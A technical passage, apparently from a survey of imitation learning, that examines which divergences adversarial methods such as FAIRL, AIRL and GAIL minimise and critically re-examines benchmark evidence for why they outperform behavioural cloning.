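This result comes from a derivation, not an experiment, but a published calculation supports it. Ni and colleagues prove that the gradient of an f-divergence between state marginals depends on the ratio through $h_f(u) = f(u) - f'(u)u$. This is the bracket from the gradient test with its sign reversed, and the algebra is the same for states as for state-action pairs. They list $h_f$ as $-u$ for the forward KL, $1 - \log u$ for the reverse KL and $-\log(1+u)$ for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Reversing the signs gives the rewards $u$, $\log u$ and $\log(1+u)$,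 up to constants. They also note that $h_f$ always decreases as $u$ increases, which rules out a reward shaped like FAIRL's.

Even so, Ni and colleagues state elsewhere in their paper that FAIRL optimises the forward KL. In one appendix, Chirra and colleagues derive FAIRL's reward from $-f(u)$, though they label the divergence reverse KL. In the next, they derive $u$ as the forward KL reward. They do not mention that the two rewards rank A and B in opposite orders.

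Ghasemipour and colleagues observe that FAIRL severely penalises the learner for visiting regions where the expert goes more often than the learner does, and they interpret this as covering the expert's distribution from the outside inwards. The gradient test gives no reason to expect the last stage of that process, because the reward pushes the learner outwards when its distribution is close to the expert's.

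### Why FAIRL may have scored well anyway

In Ghasemipour and colleagues' tests on four simulated robots, FAIRL performed about as well as the reverse KL method and far better than BC, which is surprising if the reward is so wrong. The derivation assumes an optimal discriminator and small steps, and real training has neither.

Given the slope, the most plausible explanation is that the learner spent much of its training below $u = 1/e$, where the reward rises towards the expert. The reward is 0.230 for a pair that the learner visits ten times as often as the expert and 0.347 for one that it visits twice as often, so the learner moves towards the second. The reward peaks at a logit of −1, where the discriminator gives a 27% chance that the sample came from the expert. A discriminator that can easily distinguish the learner from the expert would keep most of the learner's samples below that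 peak, and a policy that moved towards the peak could end up quite close to the expert.

The tuning fits this explanation. Ghasemipour and colleagues used a gradient penalty, which discourages the discriminator from changing sharply between similar inputs. They searched over penalty weights from 0.01 to 0.5 for FAIRL and from 2 to 16 for the reverse KL method. A weaker penalty allows a more confident discriminator, with logits further from zero. They also clipped the logits to between −10 and 10, but this still allows FAIRL's reward to fall to about −220,000. They found FAIRL harder to tune, and on one robot, the four-legged Ant, its results were more sensitive to both the penalty and the scale of the reward.

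How they chose which policy to report may also have helped. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the best validation score, which was its average return over 10 test episodes. That return uses the task's true reward, which an imitator would not normally have. The rule was the same for every method, but it would benefit an unstable one most, because if a policy came close to the expert and then drifted away, they would still report its best checkpoint.

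FAIRL's reward is also positive whenever $u < 1$. In the standard versions of three of the four tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, so a learner could collect reward just by staying upright. This incentive cannot explain the result on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, because its episodes do not end early.

Chirra and colleagues obtained much worse results from FAIRL. They gave every method the same hyperparameters and fixed the length of the robot episodes, which removed the separate tuning and the reward for staying upright. They attribute the poor results to FAIRL's reward, which falls exponentially when the log ratio is positive. But when they measured log ratios during training with two other rewards, a large fraction lay between −1 and 0. The slope of FAIRL's reward has the wrong sign across that range too, so the exponential fall may be only part of the problem.

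Neither paper describes an experiment that isolates any of these explanations. The obvious test is to run the same code with $u$ in place of $-u\log u$ and track the forward KL as well as the score. Ghasemipour and colleagues used FAIRL to judge whether the direction of the KL explains why adversarial methods outperform BC, but its scores cannot settle that question if FAIRL does not minimise the forward KL.

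## What does adversarial inverse reinforcement learning minimise?

The reverse KL reward, $\log u$, comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) designed AIRL to recover the expert's reward function. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, they argued that it does so by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimising a forward KL between trajectories. Ghasemipour and colleagues later said that AIRL minimises the reverse KL between state-action marginals, and Ni and colleagues said that it does neither. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the discriminator or the policy is trained to completion first.

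### A discriminator with a reward inside it

AIRL starts from maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It assumes that the expert maximises its return plus a bonus for randomness, the same causal entropy that appears in GAIL's objective. As Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the bonus allows the model to treat poor actions as random mistakes, so imperfect demonstrations don't rule out every useful reward. The resulting policy is

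$$\pi_r(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q_r(s,a) - V_r(s)\big).$$

Here $Q_r(s,a)$ is the reward for an action plus the discounted value of what follows, including later bonuses, and $V_r(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q_r(s,a)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The difference $Q_r - V_r$ is the soft advantage, and $\pi_r$ is the soft-optimal policy for the reward $r$.

IRL then looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most likely. Up to a positive factor, the gradient of the log-likelihood is

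$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\nabla r(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\pi_r}}[\nabla r(s,a)].$$

Following the gradient raises the reward where the expert goes and lowers it where a learner trained on the current reward would go. The second average takes a lot of computation, because finding $\pi_r$ means solving a reinforcement learning problem after every adjustment to the reward.

In 2016 Finn and colleagues proposed a GAN that would update the reward and the policy together, with a discriminator that judged whole trajectories. When Fu and colleagues implemented it, it scored 461 on a simulated four-legged robot, where the expert scored 1,538. They blamed the high variance of estimates made from whole trajectories. AIRL judges single state-action pairs instead, and it scored 1,239 on the same task. Its discriminator is

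$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

A neural network learns $f$, while $\pi(a \mid s)$ comes directly from the current policy. The policy's reward is the logit:

$$\log D - \log(1-D) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s).$$

Added up over an episode, this is the return for a reward of $f$ plus the randomness bonus, so $f$ takes the place of the reward in the maximum-entropy problem. (Fu and colleagues also describe a version that splits $f$ into a reward for states and a correction term, so that the reward can transfer to new environments.)

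In the one-step problem from the previous section, the expert chooses A 60% of the time and the learner 50%. An optimal discriminator has $f = \log 0.6 = -0.511$ for A and $\log 0.4 = -0.916$ for B. Subtracting $\log 0.5$ gives rewards of 0.182 and −0.223, the same as the plain classifier's logits.

### The case for a forward KL over trajectories

Maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations is the same as minimising the forward KL from the expert's trajectories to those of $\pi_r$. BC minimises this divergence too, but it searches over policies, while IRL searches only over those that are soft-optimal for some reward in its class. If the reward can be any function of state and action, this is no restriction, because every policy is soft-optimal for the reward $\log \pi(a \mid s)$.

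Fu and colleagues write the probability of a trajectory as proportional to the product of its transition probabilities and exponentiated rewards. This matches the soft-optimal policy when the environment is deterministic. Gleave and Toyer note that in a random environment the model implies risk-seeking behaviour, because it treats the expert as having some control over chance outcomes. The causal version of maximum-entropy IRL avoids this problem by modelling only the choice of actions.

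The link to AIRL depends on whether training the discriminator follows the likelihood gradient. The gradient of the discriminator's objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[(1-D)\,\nabla f] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[D\,\nabla f].$$

Fu and colleagues rearrange this into an importance-sampling estimate of the likelihood gradient. Importance sampling estimates an average under one distribution by weighting samples from another. Here, half the samples come from the expert and half from the learner. But the weights would be correct only if the expert's half came from the distribution $\rho_\pi(s)\exp f(s,a)$. Arenz and Neumann point out this mismatch, as do Ni and colleagues. Both groups conclude that the two gradients agree only after the learner has matched the expert and the discriminator is optimal.

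That conclusion is slightly too strong. Suppose $f = \log \pi$, so that $D = \tfrac12$ for every pair. The discriminator's gradient is then

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\nabla f] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[\nabla f]\big).$$

Since $\pi$ is soft-optimal for $f = \log \pi$, this is exactly half the likelihood gradient, however far the learner is from the expert. The wrong weights therefore only halve the step. *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping* (2024) states an equivalence under similar conditions, with no discounting and with $f$ and $\pi$ being the soft advantage and the soft-optimal policy for the current reward.

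To meet these conditions, an algorithm would have to solve the reinforcement learning problem again after every small change to the reward, which AIRL was meant to avoid. As the discriminator learns to separate the two sets of samples, $D$ moves away from ½ and the discriminator's gradient diverges from the likelihood gradient. A fully trained discriminator has a gradient of zero, while the likelihood gradient for the same $f$ is usually not zero. Gleave and Toyer therefore classify AIRL as an approximation to maximum-entropy IRL. But the original claim still appears in papers such as *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which says that the discriminator's objective "aligns precisely with learning the reward function".

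### The case for a reverse KL between marginals

Ghasemipour and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that the discriminator is fully trained while the policy changes slowly. Setting AIRL's formula equal to the optimal discriminator, $\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$, and solving for $f$ gives

$$f(s,a) = \log \rho_E(s,a) - \log \rho_\pi(s) = \log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)} + \log \pi_E(a \mid s).$$

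Subtracting $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ leaves a policy reward of $\log u$. A small policy step on this reward reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \Vert \rho_E)$, by the gradient test of the previous section.

Ni and colleagues correctly point out that this $f$ contains the learner's own state marginal, so it changes as the learner changes and is not a fixed reward. (Their formula omits a logarithm and gives $\exp f$ instead of $f$, but this doesn't affect the point.) They conclude that AIRL does not minimise the reverse KL, but this doesn't follow. The policy trains on $f - \log\pi$, which is the correct reward for the reverse KL at each step, and the rewards in f-MAX and GAIL change with the learner in the same way.

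The dependence on the learner also disappears as training succeeds. Once the state marginals match, $f = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, the expert's soft advantage. A new learner trained from scratch on this reward, with the randomness bonus, would recover the expert's policy. A plain classifier at the same point outputs ½ everywhere, so its reward is zero for every action and would not help a new learner imitate the expert.

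The two accounts therefore describe the same algorithm run at different relative speeds. If the policy is fully optimised after each small change to the discriminator, and $f$ stays equal to the policy's log-probabilities, AIRL follows the likelihood gradient and reduces the forward KL between trajectories. If the discriminator is fully optimised after each small change to the policy, AIRL reduces the reverse KL between marginals. In practice, the policy and discriminator usually take turns training for a limited number of updates, so neither description is exact.

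### What happens when the policy takes a large step

Ordinary adversarial methods freeze the whole reward during the policy step. As Arenz and Neumann emphasise, AIRL's policy objective freezes only $f$ and lets the $-\log \pi$ term change with the policy. Let $\rho_{\text{old}}$ be the marginal of the policy on which the discriminator was trained, so that $f = \log\rho_E(s,a) - \log\rho_{\text{old}}(s)$. Adding and subtracting $\log\rho_\pi(s)$ shows what the policy step maximises:

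$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[f - \log \pi] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s,a) \Vert \rho_E(s,a)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s) \Vert \rho_{\text{old}}(s)\big).$$

The last term has its minimum, zero, at the old policy. Its gradient there is therefore zero, so a small step reduces the reverse KL. Further from the old policy, the term rewards the learner for visiting different states than before, whether or not the expert visits them.

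The one-step problem has only one state, so the extra term is always zero. A learner that fully optimises $f - \log\pi$ reproduces the expert's 60/40 split exactly. If the reward were fixed at $\log u$, the learner would choose A every time. Letting $-\log\pi$ change is therefore an improvement when the learner's choices do not affect which states it visits.

Suppose the learner chooses left or right at a fork and then stays on that road forever, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The expert takes each road half the time and the learner goes left 60% of the time, so the reverse KL is 0.020. The reward is $f = \log(0.5/0.6) = -0.182$ on the left road and $f = \log(0.5/0.4) = 0.223$ on the right. The learner collects this reward at every step, so the right road's advantage of 0.405 per step adds up to about 40. The bonus for choosing randomly at the fork is at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and the learner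 receives it only once.

A learner that fully optimises this objective almost never goes left, and the reverse KL rises to 0.69. Retraining the discriminator then makes the left road more attractive, and the learner switches to it. A small step to 55/45 would instead have cut the reverse KL to 0.005.

### Arenz and Neumann's bound

Arenz and Neumann wanted a guarantee that holds for steps of any size. They start by splitting the reverse KL:

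$$-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \Vert \rho_E) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_{\text{old}}}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \Vert \rho_{\text{old}}).$$

The first term uses only the ratio that the discriminator has already estimated. The second requires the new policy's marginal, which is unknown until that policy has been run. They therefore replace it with the KL between the new and old policies' trajectories, which is at least as large and depends only on the action probabilities:

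$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \Vert \rho_{\text{old}}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \Vert \pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The result is an upper bound on the reverse KL that is exact at the old policy. If a new policy lowers the bound, it lowers the reverse KL by at least as much. The learner can then re-estimate the ratio and repeat, much like the expectation-maximisation algorithm. Arenz and Neumann call this non-adversarial imitation learning, because the policy and the discriminator no longer optimise a shared objective in opposite directions. They prove that it converges to a stationary point of the reverse KL if the ratio estimates are exact, and they present AIRL as an instance of it.

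The trouble is the weight on the penalty. The KL between trajectories adds up differences over all time steps, which is where the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from. Arenz and Neumann's derivation inserts an extra factor of $(1-\gamma)$ at this point, which reduces the weight to 1. AIRL's weight is also 1, since

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[f - \log\pi] = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_{\text{old}}}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \Vert \pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

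But the identity for large steps shows that this objective is an upper bound on $-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi \Vert \rho_E)$, and a guarantee needs a lower bound. The fork example shows that improving AIRL's objective does not always reduce the reverse KL. The next table shows where the learner ends up if it fully optimises the objective with different penalty weights.

| Penalty weight | Corresponds to | Left/right at the fork | Reverse KL |
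|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | reward frozen at $\log u$ | 0/100 | 0.69 |
| 1 | AIRL with $f$ frozen | almost exactly 0/100 | 0.69 |
| 50 | half the required weight | 40/60 | 0.020 |
| 100 | $1/(1-\gamma)$, the corrected bound | 50/50 | 0 |

With the correct weight, the learner matches the expert in one round, because in the fork one decision determines the whole trajectory and the bound is exact everywhere. In other problems the bound would be looser and the learner would need more rounds.

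Arenz and Neumann's argument therefore supports large policy steps, but for a modified algorithm with a much stronger penalty than AIRL's. This penalty grows with the effective horizon, so on long tasks it itself tends to keep the new policy close to the old one. AIRL has the same guarantee as the reverse KL version of f-MAX, and that guarantee requires small steps.

Large updates may still work in practice. Arenz and Neumann tested a related method, O-NAIL, which learns from recorded demonstrations without acting in the environment. Its policy update also uses a weight of 1. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, O-NAIL worked best with 10,000 policy updates per round, while ValueDICE, a comparable adversarial method, worked best with one. O-NAIL appeared to outperform ValueDICE across four simulated robots, but it started from a policy trained by BC and failed to learn from a random one.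 Arenz and Neumann say the experiments were not meant to show a practical advantage.

### Which algorithm is called AIRL?

The name AIRL now refers to both Fu and colleagues' algorithm and the reverse KL form of f-MAX. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested the f-MAX form as "AIRL", although its plain classifier learns no separate reward. Ni and colleagues call it f-MAX-RKL and keep the name AIRL for the original. Other papers do not distinguish between the two. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for instance, gives Fu and colleagues' discriminator and then cites Ghasemipour and colleagues for the result that AIRL minimises the reverse KL.

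With an unrestricted $f$ and a fully trained discriminator, both algorithms give the policy the same reward. They differ when training is incomplete. After a policy update, the discriminator with the policy's action probabilities built in uses the new probabilities immediately and has to learn only how the state frequencies have changed. The plain classifier has to learn both changes from new samples.

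The two versions can also perform very differently. With one demonstration on the four-legged robot, Ni and colleagues report a return of 3,585 for the plain version and −55 for their own implementation of Fu and colleagues' version, which they could not get to work well on most tasks despite extensive tuning. Both used rewards that depended only on the state, unlike the version that Fu and colleagues had found to be about as good as GAIL. The strong "AIRL" scores in Ghasemipour and colleagues' comparison with BC are therefore evidence about the reverse KL with a plain classifier, not about how well Fu and colleagues' algorithm works.

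## Why do adversarial methods beat behavioural cloning when demonstrations are few?

Adversarial methods score much higher than behavioural cloning on simulated robots when demonstrations are few. Ghasemipour and colleagues designed FAIRL to find out which part of the adversarial objective causes this advantage.

### Two hypotheses and four robots

BC differs from the reverse KL method in having no state term and in using the forward KL. Ghasemipour and colleagues based a hypothesis on each difference. The first is that reward usually depends more on the state than on the action, so a learner gains by explicitly matching the states the expert visits.

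The second explanation concerns the direction of the KL divergence. A learner that cannot match the expert exactly will spread out under the forward KL to cover everything the expert does ("mode-covering"), whereas under the reverse KL it will concentrate on part of that behaviour ("mode-seeking"). They reasoned that with little data, it may be better to imitate part of the expert's behaviour well.

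Separating the hypotheses requires a method that has the state term but keeps the forward KL, and FAIRL was meant to be that method. If it scored as well as the reverse KL method, the direction of the KL could not explain the gap.

They trained experts for four simulated robots with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and recorded 4, 16 or 32 trajectories from each, keeping only every twentieth step. Each method ran with three random seeds, and the policy selected from each run played 50 test episodes. The table gives average returns when the policy always takes its most likely action. "AIRL" here is the reverse KL method with a plain classifier.

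| Trajectories | Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | BC | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| 4 | AIRL | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| 4 | FAIRL | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |
| 16 | BC | 641 | 258 | 656 | 2,543 |
| 16 | AIRL | 8,132 | 5,811 | 4,499 | 3,417 |
| 16 | FAIRL | 8,275 | 6,267 | 4,824 | 3,429 |
| 32 | BC | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2,253 |
| 32 | AIRL | 8,347 | 5,984 | 4,433 | 3,425 |
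| 32 | FAIRL | 8,302 | 6,365 | 4,807 | 3,428 |
| 32 | DAgger | 8,418 | 6,978 | 4,874 | 3,460 |

Both adversarial methods beat BC in every comparison, and with four trajectories they come close to DAgger on HalfCheetah. BC barely improves with eight times as much data. On Walker, its score falls when the number of trajectories rises from 4 to 16, but this could be chance because the three seeds varied widely with 4 trajectories (a standard deviation of 1,286).

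Ghasemipour and colleagues wrote that the results "conclusively" show state matching to be the main reason for the gap. They took no position on whether mode-seeking also helps.

### Is the result conclusive?

The gap between adversarial methods and behavioural cloning is too large to doubt, but its cause is much less certain. FAIRL's reward does not follow the gradient of the forward KL, so the experiment cannot rule out the direction of the KL as an explanation.

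The adversarial learners act in the simulator throughout training and learn from the consequences of their own mistakes, while BC learns only from the recordings. The experiment therefore changes both the objective and the access to the environment, and a correct forward KL method would not fix this.

Ghasemipour and colleagues also cite DAgger's similar scores as support, since DAgger is designed to correct the mismatch between the learner's states and the expert's. But they ran DAgger for 200 rounds of 8,000 steps, and the expert labelled every state, for a total of 1.6 million labels. An episode on these robots lasts at most 1,000 steps, so 32 thinned trajectories contain at most about 1,600 labels. DAgger therefore had roughly a thousand times as many labels as BC, and we can't tell from its scores whether it benefited from better-placed labels or just from more of them.

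The thinning probably hurts BC most. Four full-length trajectories contain 4,000 steps, but BC trained on only 200. An adversarial learner uses the recorded steps only as examples for its discriminator and generates the rest of its data itself. Thinning was already standard in this field, but Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, see little practical justification for it. Someone who had recorded 4,000 steps would normally use them all.

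The choice of checkpoints by true return is a smaller concern here, since it could hardly turn a score like −62 into 8,000.

Arulkumaran and Lillrank gave every method the same tuning budget in a different simulator, and the ranking changed. On HalfCheetah, BC scored 509, AIRL 24 and FAIRL −1,411. BC also beat both on Ant and Hopper but lost to both on Walker2D. However, their data were not scarce. About 50,000 steps from a demonstrator of middling skill remained after thinning. Weak reinforcement learning may also have held the adversarial methods back. On Walker2D, their reinforcement learning algorithm scored only 535 when trained on the true reward, about half the demonstrator's 1,107. It scored 1,299 on HalfCheetah, so this does not explain the adversarial methods' poor scores there.

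### BC does constrain where the learner goes

It is tempting to say that BC ignores the expert's states, but its loss does limit how far the learner can stray from them. As the first section explained, the dynamics cancel from the ratio of the expert's trajectory probability $p_E$ to the learner's $p_\pi$, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_E \,\Vert\, p_\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \pi_E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big] = T\varepsilon,$$

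where $\varepsilon$ is the BC loss per step. This is why BC can minimise a divergence between whole trajectories without knowing the dynamics or running the policy.

If behavioural cloning (BC) has a per-step loss of $\varepsilon$ over a horizon of $T$ steps, the KL divergence between its marginals and the expert's is at most $T\varepsilon$, or $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ with discount factor $\gamma$. BC therefore also matches the expert's states if its loss is small compared with one over the horizon, which is hard to achieve on a long task.

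### Quadratic and linear bounds

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that behavioural cloning's loss in return can grow with the square of the horizon. If the learner makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps, and a mistake can lose all the remaining reward, up to $T$ steps' worth, then the loss can be of order $\varepsilon T^2$.

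In a simple example, a learner walks along a cliff edge and earns one point per step. At each step, it has a 0.001 probability of stepping off. If it cannot climb back, it loses on average about 5 points in a walk of 100 steps and about 368 in a walk of 1,000. If it could get back onto the path at the next step, it would lose only 0.1 points in the shorter walk and 1 point in the longer one.

Xu and colleagues extended the analysis to discounted tasks and compared BC with GAIL. With rewards no larger than $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, they prove

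$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \frac{2\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}}, \qquad J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\varepsilon_f}\right).$$

The behavioural cloning bound is quadratic in the effective horizon, and the GAIL bound is linear. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives the same two rates as a side result.

But the two errors measure different things. $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}$ is the average KL between action choices in the expert's states, while $\varepsilon_f$ is an f-divergence between state-action marginals. The GAIL bound assumes that the learner has already matched the marginals closely, which is the hard part. Xu and colleagues say the bound doesn't mean GAIL is better overall.

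The trajectory identity puts the two on the same scale. BC guarantees a marginal KL of at most $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}/(1-\gamma)$. Putting this into the bound on returns from the first section, with Pinsker's inequality, gives

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}}{1-\gamma}} \;=\; \frac{\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{BC}}}.$$

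The exponent is 3/2 instead of 2, so the square-root bound of Xu and colleagues cannot be tight, although they describe it as tight up to a constant. Two returns can never differ by more than $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ their bound is informative only for a BC loss below 0.00005 nats, while the bound above is informative up to 0.02 nats. The quadratic rate does hold when $\varepsilon$ is a rate of mistakes and enters the bound without the square root, as in the cliff example.

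### What a small sample can tell a discriminator

Neither bound explains why a few demonstrations should be enough. This is especially hard to explain for GAIL, because the exact Jensen-Shannon divergence is useless on a small sample. Robot states are continuous, so the learner almost never lands exactly on one of 200 recorded points. The divergence between those points and the learner's distribution is therefore $\log 2$, its maximum, however good the policy. A flexible enough discriminator could memorise the points and reject everything else.

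So any ability to generalise must come from limits on the discriminator. Xu and colleagues analyse the largest difference in average score that any discriminator in a restricted class $\mathcal D$ can find. If the true reward is a weighted sum of functions in $\mathcal D$ plus a constant, then with high probability

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \frac{\lVert r\rVert_{\mathcal D}}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\text{approximation error} + \text{estimation error} + \text{optimisation error}\big).$$

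The factor $\lVert r\rVert_{\mathcal D}$ is the smallest total weight needed to reproduce the reward as a weighted sum of discriminators in the class $\mathcal D$. A richer discriminator class lowers this factor but increases the estimation error. In the experiments, a moderate gradient penalty, which restricts the discriminator, worked better than a strong one or none.

This bound is linear in the horizon, but its estimation error shrinks only with the square root of the number $m$ of demonstrated pairs. To keep the loss in return fixed, $m$ has to grow with the square of the horizon. For a deterministic expert that the policy class can represent, Xu and colleagues' bound for BC is proportional to

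$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\frac{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert}{m},$$

where $\lvert\Pi\rvert$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from. There too $m$ has to grow with the square of the horizon. Measured in demonstrations, then, these bounds give GAIL no advantage on long tasks. They do differ in what the demonstrations have to pin down: a policy for BC, and a way of scoring behaviour for GAIL.

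Xu and colleagues did find an effect of horizon in their experiments. With three expert trajectories on three simulated robots, BC fell further behind GAIL as they raised the discount factor, which lengthens the effective horizon. With many demonstrations, BC was competitive again.

### Matching moments

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) explains compounding errors without f-divergences. A moment is the average of some function over a policy's behaviour. If the learner matches the expert on every moment in a class that contains the true reward, it must earn the same return. An adversary looks for the moment with the largest mismatch, and the learner tries to reduce that mismatch.

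Imitation methods can be classified by which functions they match and whether they match them on the expert's states or the learner's. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is the remaining mismatch per step, measured after rescaling the functions to a common range.

| What the learner matches | What it needs | Examples | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, over its own runs | the environment | GAIL | order $\varepsilon T$ |
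| Action values, in the expert's states | demonstrations only | BC, ValueDICE | order $\varepsilon T^2$ |
| Action values, in its own states | the environment and an expert to query | DAgger | order $\varepsilon\mu T$ |

An action value, the total reward that follows an action, can be as large as $T$, which is why BC has the extra factor. Using a reward function avoids this factor because the learner sees in its own runs what its mistakes lead to.

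The constant $\mu$, which measures recoverability, bounds how much one arbitrary action can change the total reward if the expert takes over afterwards. Where the expert can undo any mistake in one step, $\mu$ is about 1 and DAgger's loss grows linearly with $T$. On the cliff, $\mu$ is about $T$, so the bound is quadratic again.

A learner that matches rewards can still fail at the cliff. Swamy and colleagues prove that when mistakes are irrecoverable, an action error of $\kappa$ in a single state can produce a performance gap on the order of $\kappa T^2$, whichever method trained the policy. The linear bound assumes a small moment error, which the learner can reach in such tasks only if its mistakes become rarer as the task gets longer.

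Reward matching also makes the search harder. In a tree with two choices at each of 20 steps, a learner matching rewards may have to search about a million paths. BC is given the expert's state at each level, so it compares only 40 options in total, but its guarantee is weaker.

ValueDICE's place in the table is relevant to the FAIRL experiment. It minimises the reverse KL between state-action marginals, so its objective has both the state term and the mode-seeking direction, but it can train on recorded data alone. Swamy and colleagues found that it did about as well as BC on most of their tasks. Their own reward-matching method, which trains in the simulator, learned a strong HalfCheetah policy from far less data than BC needed. This comparison is not perfectly controlled either, but it suggests that a state-matching objective helps mainly when the learner can practise in the simulator.

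### When BC avoids compounding errors

For years the quadratic bound was the standard argument against BC. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary BC often does better. Suppose the expert is deterministic, the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, and BC uses the log loss (the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions). Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

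$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2\lvert\Pi\rvert/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of complete trajectories and $R$ is the largest total reward an episode can give. The horizon $T$ does not appear separately. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R = T$ and the loss grows linearly with $T$ instead of quadratically.

The proof depends on counting whole trajectories. Let $p$ be the probability that the expert and the learner choose different actions at least once during an episode. Their episodes are identical until the first disagreement, so $p$ is the same whichever of them is acting. Episodes without a disagreement earn the same reward, so the loss is at most $Rp$. By the trajectory identity, BC with the log loss is maximum likelihood over whole trajectories, which means that $n$ trajectories reduce $p$ to roughly $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$, regardless of their length.

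The older argument starts from the error rate per step and, for each mistake, counts every later step in the episode as lost. Suppose a fraction $p$ of episodes, each $T$ steps long, contain mistakes. If the mistakes fill those episodes, the error rate per step can be as high as $p$, but each episode can be lost only once. If each of those episodes contains a single mistake, that mistake can lose the rest of the episode, but the error rate is only $p/T$. The quadratic bound combines the high error rate of the first case with the large loss per mistake of the second.

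If the learner needs separate parameters for each time step, $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert$ grows with $T$ and the quadratic rate returns. If the expert acts randomly, the loss falls only as $1/\sqrt n$, and in the worst case the required number of demonstrations grows as $T^2$. In these settings, Foster and colleagues prove that even a learner that can query the expert cannot improve on BC for every policy class. They note that methods that practise in the environment can still do better for particular classes.

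In a test of the prediction on Walker2d, using complete trajectories from a deterministic expert, behavioural cloning's shortfall did not grow with the length of the walk. It did grow with string length in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, because longer strings need a more complex policy.

BC failed badly for Ghasemipour and colleagues, even though their learner had the same architecture as the expert and was trained by maximum likelihood. The policy class was therefore not the problem, but their expert was stochastic, and thinning removed 95% of each trajectory. More fundamentally, a bound that does not depend on the horizon can still require a lot of data. Their HalfCheetah policy network has roughly 70,000 weights, so $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert$ is far larger than four, and the bound gives no useful guarantee for four trajectories.

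### Policies that cannot copy the expert

Foster and colleagues' guarantee weakens when no available policy matches the expert. If the best policy errs on a fraction $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{apx}}$ of the expert's steps, the loss can be of order $RT\varepsilon_{\mathrm{apx}}$, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) reviews later work confirming that error amplification returns in this setting.

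Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, argue that practice then becomes essential. The learner is bound to make some mistakes, and only by acting can it discover which ones are expensive. They also analyse an idealised algorithm that picks, from a finite class, the policy whose marginal is closest to the demonstrations. Apart from sampling error, its loss is at most

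$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\,\lVert \rho_\pi - \rho_E\rVert_1.$$

This is linear in the horizon, which supports the case for matching marginals, but the algorithm has to know the environment's dynamics. However, according to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), no known method based on estimating marginals achieves the best dependence on the horizon for general policy classes, even when the class contains the expert.

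Noise in the demonstrations can be even worse. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that if noise corrupts the expert's actions at a rate $\eta$, the error of any offline method can grow exponentially with the horizon $T$. The paper's upper bound on this error contains the factor $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, which is about 240 for 10% noise and 50 steps.

### Continuous actions

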